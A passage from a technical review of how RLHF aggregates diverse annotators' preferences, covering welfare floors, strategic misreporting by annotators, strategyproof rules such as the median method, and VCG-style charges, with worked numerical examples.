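| Floor | Share of A | Share of C | Utility of group M | Utility of group m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 25% | 75% | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.515 | 54% | 46% | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |

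With a floor of 0.40, group M's extra weight is 0.3, which raises its total weight from 0.6 to 0.9. A and C then both have a weighted sum of 0.67, while B has 0.65. Because A and C tie, the floor determines how often to give A. The extra weight is also the rate at which average utility falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.01 lowers average utility by 0.003. The highest possible floor, about 0.515, gives the same mixture as max-min training.

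Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to data from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. They reduced the responses to 15 features, estimated each person's weights and calculated the welfare each rule would produce, without training a language model. The utilitarian rule left some people worse off than a coin toss would, as did pooled RLHF and a strategyproof rule that decides each question as a randomly chosen person would.

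Floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but stricter floors lowered average welfare more. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people. The paper presents these results in charts and doesn't give numbers for how many people the rules harmed or how much the floors lowered average welfare.

"Harm" here makes no distinction between slightly disappointing someone about the length of an answer and giving them dangerous advice. The guarantee also applies to people's estimated preferences. The model of individual choices predicted 74.5% of new comparisons correctly, so some people above their estimated floor may really be below it. The guarantee covers every annotator, but not users who never took part.

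### Hard cases

Because egalitarian welfare ignores group size, a tiny group can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose 0.1% of the population get a utility of 0.20 from responses A, B or C, and everyone gets 0.21 from a nearly useless fourth response. Max-min training would always produce the fourth response. The tiny group would gain 0.01, while average utility would fall from 0.58 to 0.21. Wojtowicz and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When they removed someone whose floor was constraining the model, everyone else benefited.

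A floor of 0.20 would avoid this outcome, since C already meets it. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider floors that depend on the best result each person could get. For instance, a person's loss compared with a coin toss might be limited to 5% of their best result. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten then doesn't change what their floor requires. Another option is to limit how much the developer may reduce everyone else's welfare to accommodate one person.

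They also propose asking people to accept a loss if others gain enough. The rule requires

(1 − γ) · personal loss ≤ γ · gain in average welfare,

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures public spirit. If γ is 0, nobody has to accept any loss. In the example population, moving from B to C costs each member of group M 0.2 and raises the average by 0.08, so the rule allows it only if γ is at least 0.71. This is a flexible compromise, but the developer still has to choose γ.

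Small groups' rewards are also hard to estimate. Suppose ten groups are equally well served, and each group's estimated reward has a standard error of 0.1. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 0.15 below the true value, so training will prioritize a group that only appears to be behind. A group with a hundredth as much data as another has about ten times the error, so small groups are especially likely to look worst off by chance. Estimates for individual annotators are even noisier. When Wojtowicz and colleagues used each half of their data to estimate how each annotator's participation affected the others, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

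APPA's running record reduces this noise somewhat by giving 80% of the weight to past scores, but it can't correct a predictor that is consistently wrong about a group. A developer could move uncertain estimates towards the population average, but this might hide real differences between an unusual group and the rest. Collecting more comparisons from small groups seems better where the budget allows. With separate reward models, the extra data mainly makes the estimates more accurate, while in pooled training it would also increase those groups' influence.

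Some groups want things the model should not provide. If a small group wants help with fraud, a refusal gives its members low utility, so max-min training moves the model towards helping them. A floor can have the same effect, because these users count as harmed if the model refuses more often than a coin toss would. Adding the fraud victims as a group might reverse this, but they may not be among the annotators, like the restaurant owner in the earlier example.

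Developers can answer this objection by deciding which responses are acceptable before combining preferences, and protecting the worst-off group only within those limits. This seems right for fraud, where the victims have a stronger claim than the users. It is harder to apply to disputed subjects, because a majority could call a minority's wishes harmful just to exclude them. Developers therefore need to justify each exclusion by the harm it prevents, not by how unpopular the request is.

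The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose the example population lives in two regions, each with 60% of its people in group M and 40% in group m. Both regions have average utilities of 0.46 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.58 for C. If the developer protects the worse-off region, the policy always answers C, as under utilitarian welfare, and members of group M get only 0.3. Grouping by country, as Srewa and colleagues did, can hide disagreement in the same way. It also gives every country the same starting weight, whatever its population.

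Protecting individuals rather than groups would avoid the need to define groups, but it requires reliable estimates for every person. Another option is to cluster people by their choices, but in a simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues, clustering only partly recovered even three simple groups. A developer can at least test several groupings and see whether the same people remain badly served. With any grouping, max-min training gives more influence to people who appear badly off, so annotators may have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

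## When an annotator gains by misreporting

All the methods so far assume that annotators answer honestly. But annotators who know how a developer will combine their answers can sometimes get a result they prefer by answering falsely, as in the earlier example of three people who set the length of a response by averaging. Conitzer and colleagues give a similar example in which an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 out of 10 gives it a 0 to offset two ratings of 6.

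They add that every reasonable voting rule will sometimes reward strategic misreporting. Developers need to know how much damage it could do and whether real annotators are in a position to try it.

### What counts as strategic misreporting

Strategic misreporting means giving answers that don't reflect one's real preferences in order to get a better result. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), each annotator has a true reward function, and an honest annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that function. A strategic annotator picks a different function and answers as if it were her own. Under the paper's definition of strategyproofness, a result is better for an annotator if it gives her higher expected utility from the final policy.

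The definition applies to the function behind an annotator's choices, not to single answers. Otherwise, an annotator who corrected a random slip could count as a manipulator.

A careless annotator has a low β, and her wrong choices serve no purpose, unlike those of a strategic annotator. Someone who prefers the wrong answer to an algebra question because she doesn't know the mathematics is honestly mistaken. Outside attackers tamper with training data to damage a model or plant some behaviour in it, and may have no preferences about its ordinary answers.

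Whether an annotator is answering honestly also depends on what she was asked to do. If she was asked to apply company guidelines and does so, her answer is honest even if she would like the model to behave differently.

Misreported preferences can look like sincere ones in the data. If members of group m falsely claim to prefer B to C, their comparisons are the same as those of people who really do prefer B. Strategic answers also tend to be consistent, so a developer who removes noisy annotators will probably keep the strategic ones.

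### Three misreports in the example population

The table shows one successful misreport under each of three rules. In every case the other group answers honestly, and the model always gives the winning response.

| Rule | Honest winner | Misreport | New winner | Utility of the misreporting group | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A | Group m ranks B above C | B | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
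| Utilitarian | C | Group M reports 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C | A | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.58 → 0.46 |
| Egalitarian | B | Group m reports 0 for A and B | C | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.50 → 0.58 |

The Borda case applies to pooled training when choices are nearly deterministic. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned of such misreports when they published their theorem. With honest answers, the Borda counts are 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.40 for C. Group m cannot make C win, because its members already vote for C in every comparison, but they can help B by voting for it against C. B then wins all its comparisons with C instead of 60% of them, so its Borda count rises to 0.70 and it overtakes A.

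Under the utilitarian rule, group M can make A win with a much smaller exaggeration than the one in the table. Any report above 0.8 for A and below 0.2 for C is enough, with B left at 0.5. If group M makes the report in the table and the scale stops at 1, group m cannot make C win again. It already reports 1.0 for C, and even if it lowers its report for A to 0, A beats C by 0.60 to 0.40. But group m can make B win by raising only its report for B, from 0.5 to 1. B then beats A by 0.70 to 0.64, and group m gets 0.5 instead of 0.1.

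Group M may be able to put A ahead of C without stating a false number. When a developer averages reward functions fitted to each person's comparisons, A overtakes C once group M's choice precision β is more than 1.5 times group m's. If everyone starts at β = 10, members of group M only have to pick A over C slightly more than 99.75% of the time instead of 98.2%.

The egalitarian misreport works as shown if the developer has to choose a single response. Max-min training can also mix responses. The same report then leads the policy to give A and C half the time each, which raises group m's true utility much less, from about 0.515 to 0.55. Group m does better by claiming to get little from C as well. If it reports utilities of 0, 0 and 0.3, it appears no better off than group M under any mixture, so the policy always answers C. Group m could make this claim through ratings of satisfaction,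 but not through comparisons alone.

Two of the three misreports raise average utility. Group m has more at stake than group M, and neither the Borda count nor the egalitarian rule fully reflects this. When group m manipulates either rule, it happens to push the result towards a higher average. Manipulation won't always have this effect, because a group's success depends on how well it understands the rule and how many of its members join in, and a group with little at stake may be good at both.

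The false reports also remain in the training data. A reward model trained on them will score answers like B above answers like C, and may do so on other prompts too. Group m's misreporting could then make the cautious answer lose on prompts where it might have won an honest vote.

### How much one annotator can do

In these examples a whole group misreports, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single annotator can gain by misreporting if the developer estimates a reward function for each annotator and then combines them. Their first example has two annotators and two responses, X and Y, with two features, called detail and warmth here. The first annotator values only detail and the second only warmth.

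| Response | Detail | Warmth | Utility for annotator 1 | Utility for annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A utilitarian developer chooses X, which has an average utility of 0.5, compared with 0.375 for Y. Annotator 1 can change this choice by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. Her reported utility for X then falls to 0, because her reported dislike of its warmth offsets her liking for its detail, while her reported utility for Y stays at 0.75. The reported averages become 0.25 for X and 0.375 for Y, so the developer switches to Y. Annotator 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and annotator 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

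The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose annotator 2 puts a weight of one half on each of detail and warmth. She gets 0.5 from X and 0.375 from Y, so X has the higher minimum utility. When annotator 1 claims to dislike warmth, her reported utility for X is again 0, and the method chooses Y. In this version the average utility rises, from 0.50 to about 0.56. The example assumes that the policy always gives the same response. If it can mix X and Y, it gives Y about 57% of the time, and annotator 1 still gains, with a utility of 0.64 instead of 0.5.

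Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove a stronger result about Zhong and colleagues' method, applied to average utility. Even with unlimited data, one strategic annotator can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. The example in their proof uses a feature that nobody cares about.

Suppose ten annotators each get a utility of 0.1 from response X and nothing from Y, while an eleventh gets nothing from X and 0.01 from Y. If everyone reports honestly, the developer chooses X. But Y also has many bullet points, a feature to which everyone is indifferent. The eleventh annotator pretends to care only about bullet points, and as strongly as the method allows. Her reported utility for Y is then about 1, just above the total that the ten others report for X. The developer chooses Y, and average utility falls from about 0.09 to 0.0009. If her true benefit from Y were smaller, average utility would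 fall by an even larger factor.

The example depends on letting annotators report much stronger preferences than the honest ones feel. One person can outweigh ten because each of the ten cares only a tenth as much as the method allows anyone to claim. The proof also adds up the annotators' utilities, although the paper defines welfare as their average. This doesn't affect the proportion of welfare lost, but it does affect the absolute loss. In this construction, the loss in average utility shrinks towards zero as the number of annotators grows. The "arbitrarily large misalignment" in Kleine Buening and colleagues' abstract therefore holds for the proportion of welfare lost, and a developer with thousands of annotators might reasonably be less alarmed.

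### Pooled RLHF as a randomly drawn annotator

Both methods in those proofs keep a separate reward function for each annotator or cluster. Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more reassuring result for pooled RLHF, which has no separate reward functions. Under their assumptions, a pooled model gives each person the same welfare as randomly choosing, for each question the model faces, one of the annotators who label that kind of question and answering as that person would.

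The explanation resembles the one for the Borda theorem, where the fitted scores correctly predict every response's total wins. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the scores correctly predict the total for each feature. The model's choices therefore favour length, caution or any other feature exactly as much overall as the annotators' choices did. These totals make up the impact vector, which determines everyone's welfare when utilities are linear. Only the totals match, so the model may answer a particular question quite differently from the lottery.

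Now suppose annotators always pick the response they prefer. An annotator controls only which response she votes for on each question. If she votes for the one she likes less, the lottery gives that response more often and she gains nothing on the other questions. Honest voting is therefore best for her whatever the others do, and pooled RLHF is strategyproof in this limit.

When choices are less precise, an annotator can gain by exaggerating. At β = 10, members of group M pick A over B 88% of the time, and A wins 54% of the pooled comparisons. If they always picked A, it would win 61%. With a model that answers in these proportions, their exaggeration would raise their average utility from 0.607 to 0.621. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this setting, the more an annotator exaggerates their preferences, the more they gain, so no report is optimal.

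It is an odd kind of lie, because the annotator still votes for the response she prefers and only avoids the occasional vote for the other one. A developer who asks for careful work would welcome it, and an annotator whose slips come from haste could do it by slowing down. But it still affects other people, because more consistent choices carry less information about how much each group has at stake, as the comparison of different values of β showed.

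Wojtowicz and colleagues also limit how far pooled RLHF can be from its strategyproof version. The distance is at most the average size of the feature differences between responses, multiplied by the average across annotators of

e^(−β · g),

where g is the smallest utility difference that the annotator has on any question. In the example population, g is 0.2 for group M and 0.4 for group m. The average is about 0.09 at β = 10 and 0.00003 at β = 50. For real annotators the limit is much weaker, because nearly everyone will be almost indifferent on some question. That makes g close to zero and the exponential close to 1.

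### Why this does not contradict the Borda example

Under the Borda count, group m gained by misreporting when choices were nearly deterministic, but Wojtowicz and colleagues find that honesty is best under those conditions. The two results involve different uses of the model's scores. In the Borda example, the model always gives the response with the highest score. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' study, it chooses between two responses at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for their scores.

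Suppose the questions are the three pairs from the example population, each equally common. If everyone answers honestly and without errors, the model gives group m an average utility of 0.47. If group m ranks B above C, its average utility falls to 0.41. Its members have voted against their favourite on one of the three questions, and their votes for B don't make A less likely overall. Under a rule that picks a single winner, the same votes help group m because they decide which response comes first.

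Ordinary RLHF lies between these cases, depending on how strongly λ penalizes moving away from the reference policy. The next table shows group m's utility, assuming that the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often and that choices are nearly deterministic.

| λ | Group m answers honestly | Group m ranks B above C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

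The misreport leaves the annotator worse off at λ = 1, makes almost no difference at 0.5 and benefits them considerably at 0.05. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that chooses among three responses, but the pattern is what we would expect from it. A developer who trains the model strongly towards high scores gives annotators more reason to misreport.

The result also requires people's utilities and the model's rewards to be weighted sums of the same features. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that if the features leave out something people care about, or if training changes the features, the guarantee applies only to an approximation. Full fine-tuning does change a language model's internal features.

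Finally, each kind of question must be as common in the training data as it is in use. Otherwise an annotator might lie, with no harm to herself, about a kind of question that users never ask, if the lie moved the model's weights in a direction she liked. Developers often choose training prompts to cover rare or difficult cases, so this assumption will rarely hold exactly.

### Whether annotators have a reason to try

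These theorems show what an annotator could gain, but a real annotator has a reason to misreport only if she cares about the final model. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators do care, and give the example of a labeler who misreports to reinforce narratives she favours. That seems possible on political subjects. But on most prompts, such as a comparison of two summaries of a road trip, a paid worker probably doesn't care how a future chatbot will respond.

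Paid annotators do have an interest in keeping their jobs. OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT partly by their agreement with its researchers, so an applicant could improve her chances by guessing what the researchers would say. This also produces answers that differ from the annotator's own view, but it pulls the data towards the developer's preferences rather than hers.

Users who choose between two answers have more reason to care, because they may end up using the next version of the model. But if the chatbot is personalised, so that a user's feedback affects only her own version, false feedback mostly makes that version worse for her. The conflict arises when many people's feedback shapes one shared model.

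An annotator who does care may still not know enough to manipulate the result. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters may have less incentive to misreport when they don't know one another's preferences or which rule will apply. They warn against relying on this, just as keeping a computer's design secret doesn't guarantee its security. Developers publish little about how they combine feedback, but the basic method of pooled RLHF is widely known.

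How much an annotator needs to know depends on the misreport. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, it always pays to pick one's favourite every time, so an annotator can do it without knowing anything about the others. Ranking B above C in the Borda example is riskier. Suppose group M expects this and replies by ranking C above B, while it keeps A first. The winner then depends on what both groups do:

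| | Group m answers honestly | Group m ranks B above C |
|---|---|---|
| Group M answers honestly | A | B |
| Group M ranks C above B | C | A |

If group M correctly guesses that group m is misreporting, it gets A. If group m has answered honestly, group M's misreporting elects C, its least favourite. Group m can also do worse by misreporting, because when group M ranks C above B in its answers, honest answers would have given group m its favourite. In each of the four cases, one of the groups would do better by changing its answers, so neither has a safe strategy. In a real dataset, annotators would have to make such guesses about thousands of people and about responses they never see.

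### How many people it takes

A single annotator usually has little effect on pooled training. In a pool of 100 people who label equally often, 21 of the 40 members of group m would have to rank B above C for B to overtake A. One person also gains little by exaggerating. Suppose a member of group M supplies one label in every thousand and always picks A over B instead of picking it 88% of the time. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, her utility rises by about 0.00002, a gain that almost any effort would outweigh.

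Each annotator's share of the comparisons varies across public datasets. The 115 annotators behind Anthropic's HH dataset supplied nearly 1% each on average, while the 3,603 people in Community Alignment supplied about 0.03% each. The share can be much higher on a narrow subject. If only three annotators can judge answers in a particular language, each supplies about a third of the comparisons in that language. Methods that estimate individual rewards can also give one person more influence than her share of the labels, as the example with eleven annotators showed.

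An organised group avoids most of these limits. It can tell its members how to vote, and it can choose a subject where they all want the same thing. It may also be able to submit more labels than its size justifies. Conitzer and colleagues discuss false-name-proofness, which means nobody can benefit by taking part more than once under different accounts. They consider it relevant to voting over the internet but not to a meeting where people raise their hands. Feedback buttons in a chatbot are more like the internet vote, whereas a company that hires and pays its annotators usually knows who they are.

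But such a group may not need to lie. When group m supplied half of the labels instead of 40%, the result of the comparison between A and B changed although everyone answered honestly. A campaign can therefore shift a model by getting its supporters to label more often, even if every label is sincere. A strategyproof rule does not prevent this, because it only removes the reward for false answers. Contributors can also influence the result through their choice of comparisons, which An and Du mention as a separate option for people who understand the rule. Users who write their own prompts have some control over that choice.

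Organised groups of users thus seem the most plausible source of strategic feedback, and ordinary paid workers the least. A paid worker with strong political views might still misreport on a few subjects, but to have much effect she would need colleagues who did the same or a subject that few others label. This ranking is a judgement based on motives and opportunities, since nobody in this literature has compared the three.

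### Evidence of strategic feedback

None of these papers documents a real annotator who misreported to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems about invented populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from what voting theorists know about the Borda count, and the rating example of Conitzer and colleagues is hypothetical. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real comparisons from Community Alignment, but they treat the choices as honest when they estimate each person's preferences. An and Du list manipulation by coalitions as an open problem and ask whether researchers could train voting rules to resist realistically sized groups with limited information.

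Dishonest votes are more likely on public leaderboards. On a site such as Chatbot Arena, the public votes, and a company benefits directly if its model ranks higher. Proof of manipulation there would show that people will vote falsely when the reward is large enough. It would be much weaker evidence about RLHF annotators, because promoting a product is a different aim from changing how a model answers, and a false leaderboard vote affects a ranking before it affects any training data.

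The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that annotators are honest, because most preference data is private and strategic answers can look exactly like sincere ones. Researchers could test for misreporting directly by asking people for their preferences when nothing depends on the answers, then asking again after explaining how the answers will train a model that the participants will use. A shift in the direction that the rule rewards, larger than the change from simply repeating the questions, would be evidence of strategic misreporting. The experiment would also show whether people can find a profitable misreport at all, which the theorems assume.

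## Rules and payments that make honest feedback pay

Majority vote between two responses is strategyproof. With three or more responses, very few rules are strategyproof unless the developer can make assumptions about people's preferences or charge them for their influence.

### What a strategyproof rule can achieve

The best-known limit is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It applies to voting rules that always return a single winner. If voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, which always choose one fixed voter's favourite. Nobody gains by lying under a dictatorship, because the dictator gets what she asks for and the other ballots have no effect.

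Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or can choose only between two fixed options. One example is random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and chooses her favourite. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

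Kleine Buening and colleagues use these theorems to prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof RLHF method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof needs the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for deterministic methods and its extension for randomised ones.

In the first case, dictatorship, suppose the method follows the first of ten annotators. She gets a utility of 1 from response F and 0.99 from response G, while the other nine get 0 from F and 1 from G. The method chooses F, with an average utility of 0.1, although G would give almost 1. A method that avoids dictatorship by letting only two responses ever win does even worse when everyone wants a third response.

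For the second case, suppose each of the ten annotators has a private favourite, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten value the same second choice at 0.99. Random dictatorship always picks somebody's private favourite, so the average value to an annotator is about 0.1. Votes between two fixed options rarely help, because the probability of choosing each pair must be set before any reports come in, and any of a large number of responses could be the shared second choice. This part of the proof therefore requires more possible responses than annotators, a condition that open-ended text easily meets.

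The result for randomised methods is less certain than the one for deterministic methods, because its proof relies on a theorem about rules that use only rankings, whereas an RLHF method could also use the strength of people's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that economists still have no explicit description of all the strategyproof methods for people who maximise expected utility, even for lotteries over a finite list of options.

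Random dictatorship reaches the 1/k limit if no utility is negative. Each annotator has a 1/k chance of being drawn, and when drawn, she gets at least as much utility as the best compromise would have given her. With 100 annotators, the theorem guarantees only 1% of the best compromise's average utility, but random dictatorship often does much better. In the example population, it answers A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, for an average utility of 0.508, which is 88% of what C would give.

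Strategyproof methods share a structure, which Wojtowicz and colleagues take from earlier work by the economists Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. Each annotator in effect faces a menu of outcomes that depends only on the others' reports, and the method gives her the best item for her according to her own report. The methods below differ mainly in what they put on the menu and whether the items have prices.

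### Letting the median decide

Suppose five people want answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 800 words, and each prefers lengths closer to her ideal. The average is 360 words and the median, the middle value, is 300. If the person who wants 800 words asks for 5,000 instead, the average rises to 1,200 but the median stays at 300. If the other four requests stay the same, she can change the median only by asking for fewer than 300 words. That would lower it to as little as 200, further from her ideal, so an honest request gets her the best length she can get.

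The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies only when voters can have any ranking, and here nobody can prefer both 100 and 800 words to 300. When people's tastes have this shape, the median is strategyproof for any number of people.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this idea in an RLHF method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It describes each response by d numerical features, such as detail and warmth, and assumes that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of them. The method first fits a Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's comparisons separately to estimate her weights. It then builds a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights reasonably consistent with her choices. The set shrinks as she labels more pairs.

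The method then picks one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and takes the median for each feature separately. Repeating this for every possible selection produces a range of medians. The method scores each policy by the least favourable median in that range and chooses the policy with the highest score. Zhong and colleagues used the same kind of caution, but with a welfare function instead of a median.

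The guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations form a rectangle with two features and a hyperrectangle with more. The best policy then raises every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lowers every feature with a negative one as far as possible. Because only the sign of the median matters, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature when the estimates are exact, and an annotator who likes warmth cannot gain by misreporting that preference.

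Without this assumption, more of one feature can mean less of another, and an annotator may gain by hiding that she likes one of them. Suppose the only possible responses are X and Y from the earlier example, where X has 0.5 of detail and 0.5 of warmth, and Y has 0.75 of detail and no warmth.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Utility of X | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
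| Annotator 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Median weights | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If everyone is honest, the median weights favour X, which also has the higher average utility (0.53 to 0.45). But if annotator 1 reports a weight of −1 on warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0.1. Y then scores 0.45 and X scores 0.35, so annotator 1 gets the response she prefers. If the developer could offer a response high in both features, all three annotators would want it and annotator 1 would have no reason to misreport.

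Real text involves many such trade-offs. For example, an answer can't be both as thorough and as brief as possible, and a model that is thorough on some prompts and brief on others reaches only a middling level of both. With ten features, the developer would need policies for all 1,024 combinations of high and low levels. A language model has thousands of internal features that often overlap, so the assumption seems unlikely to hold even approximately unless someone hand-picks a few nearly independent ones.

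If it does hold, the most that an annotator can gain by misreporting is, with high probability, at most a constant times

κ · √([d + log(k/δ)] / n),

where n is the number of comparisons from each annotator and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The factor κ measures how poorly her comparisons cover the mixes of features that a policy could produce. It has to allow for every possible policy, because a false report could lead to any of them. Four times as many comparisons per annotator would roughly halve the limit.

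Some incentive to exaggerate remains because the developer has to estimate the weights. If an annotator likes warmth only slightly, random mistakes may make her weight look negative, and she can guard against this by exaggerating her preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that exaggerating in the true direction is harmless because it only makes the method more likely to count her vote correctly.

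Their second bound limits how far the chosen policy falls short of the best average utility. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

√(d · log(k/δ) / k) + k · κ* · √([d + log(k/δ)] / n).

The first term accounts for the difference between the median and the average, and shrinks as the number of annotators k grows. The second is estimation error, where κ* measures only how well the data cover the best policy, for the annotator whose comparisons cover it worst. Because of the factor k, doubling the number of annotators would take about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep this term from growing. The factor k is probably too pessimistic, because the proof adds up the errors of all the annotators, but if no number in a list moves by more than 0.1, the median can't either.

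The problem with the first term is more serious, because the proof relies on the claim that the median of many annotators' weights approaches their average. This is true only if the two are equal in the whole population. If 60% of people have a weight of 0 and 40% have a weight of 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.4, and asking more people doesn't close the gap. The result needs a condition like the symmetry that Aouad and colleagues assumed for their Sign Estimator.

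The example population violates it. If we treat caution as a single feature that runs from 0 for A to 1 for C, members of group M have a weight of −0.4 and members of group m have a weight of 0.9. The average is 0.12, which favours C, but the median is −0.4, so the method chooses A. The method resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, which here lowers average utility by 0.12. More annotators or comparisons would not reduce this loss.

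### Charging people for their influence

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, from economics, also discourages exaggeration, while still taking into account how strong each person's preferences are. It chooses the option with the highest total reported value, then charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others.

Suppose the example population has 100 people, each group reports as a single party, and one unit of utility is worth one dollar to everybody. Without group M, the developer would choose C, which is worth $40 to group m. If group M's report leads to a different choice, group M pays for whatever group m loses. Its menu therefore looks like this:

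| Response | Value to group M | Charge to group M | Value after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $42 | $36 | $6 |
| B | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| C | $18 | $0 | $18 |

Group M does best by reporting honestly, which gets it C at no charge. In the earlier example, it made A win by reporting utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. It could do the same now, but it would pay $36 for a gain of $24.

This works for any set of reports. After the charge, group M is left with its own value plus the other group's reported value, minus an amount it can't affect. Group M therefore wants the sum of those two values to be as high as possible, and the developer finds the highest sum when group M reports its true values.

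Without group m, the developer would choose A, which is worth $42 to group M, while C is worth only $18 to group M. Group m therefore pays the $24 difference, or 60 cents per member, for a change worth $36 to it. The developer can't simply give this money to group M, because group M could then increase its compensation by overstating how much it likes A.

If all 100 people instead report as individuals, removing any one of them leaves C as the winner, so nobody pays. But if all 60 members of group M agree to report 1, 0.5 and 0, A wins by 64 to 40. A would still win without any one of them, so again nobody pays. VCG charges make lying unprofitable for a participant acting alone but do not stop an organised group, which seemed the most plausible source of strategic feedback.

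Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt these charges to RLHF. They imagine a company that fine-tunes one model for several client groups, such as departments of a firm or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members, and may lie about both. The company then trains the policy to maximise

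Σ w_i · v_i − D,

where w_i is the reported size of group i, v_i is the average reward that the policy earns from its reward model, and D is the usual KL penalty or a similar one.

Without charges, a group can almost always gain by misreporting. For example, if its least favourite response has a reward above zero, it can report a lower reward to make that response rarer. It can also exaggerate its size. In the example population, group M could make A beat C by claiming more than 90 members instead of its actual 60.

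An ordinary VCG charge doesn't fit this objective because the penalty D isn't part of any group's value. Sun and colleagues solve this by subtracting the penalty from the other groups' total value. The charge for group i is the highest this difference could have been without group i, minus what it is under the model the company actually trained. They prove that each group then does best by reporting both its reward model and its size honestly, whatever the others report, and that an honest group's value after the charge is never negative. For common penalties, including KL divergence, any other set of charges that makes honesty best differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

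The company also has to put the groups' reward models on a common scale. Sun and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and either to sum to 1 or to have a maximum of 1, so a group with more at stake can show it only through its size. Their charges also work only for objectives that add up the groups' values, not for Nash welfare or max-min training.

The researchers tested the scheme with the open model Llama 2 (seven billion parameters). In one test, a reward model for harmlessness represented one group and a reward model for humour represented the other. In a second test, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness. A group could lie by overstating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's rewards from its own. Both lies benefited the group that told them when there were no charges, but honesty was the best strategy with charges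 in every setting reported. The researchers chose the best policy from a short list of blended models, and the proof already guarantees that honesty is best in that case. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that, without charges, a group would benefit from exaggerating in a real language model.

Charges can also be applied to annotators who divide 100% between the responses, the kind of feedback Park and colleagues proposed. Kleine Buening and colleagues list Park and colleagues' method among those that use payments, often in the VCG style, to encourage honesty. In the earlier example, one annotator stated 90–10, another stated 50–50, and the geometric mean was 75–25. Suppose each annotator's loss is the KL divergence of the combined figures from her own. The first annotator then has a loss of 0.09 and a charge of 0.13, which is the loss she causes the second. If she says 99–1 instead,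 the combined figures become 91–9 and her loss almost disappears, but her charge rises to 0.39. Her loss and charge therefore total 0.22 if she is honest and 0.39 if she exaggerates.

### Who would pay

Charges make the most sense for clients like those Sun and colleagues describe, who already pay for the model, care how it behaves and know they are sharing it. Hired annotators, by contrast, are paid by the developer, and many of them don't care how the model will answer. They would be unlikely to accept a wage deduction because their honest opinions changed the result.

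A developer could avoid negative payments by giving every annotator a fixed fee and subtracting the charge from it. The fee doesn't depend on her report, so reporting honestly is still her best strategy. But the fee has to cover the largest charge she might face, and someone has to convert her preferences about a chatbot's answers into money. People with more money may be willing to pay more for the same improvement, which would shift the model towards their preferences even if everyone reported honestly.

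The charges also take a lot of computation. Calculating each one requires training a model without the participant being charged, so ten groups need ten extra training runs, and the 3,603 annotators of Community Alignment would need thousands. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. A company could compare the final model with versions it saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it could stop each extra run early, which preserves the incentive but may make some charges negative, meaning the company pays the client.

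Errors in the reward models matter less. If the reward model the company uses differs from the reported one by at most ε for every response, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying. For 50 members and an error of 0.01, the limit is 1, equal to one member's value for a perfect response. A group might well decide that finding the best lie isn't worth the effort.

### Voting one question at a time

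Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid payments by treating each question the model will face as a separate vote between two possible responses. Each annotator's reported weights determine which response she votes for, and a rule turns the votes into a probability for each response. The rule may differ between questions, but extra votes for a response must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must give the winning response a probability of 1.

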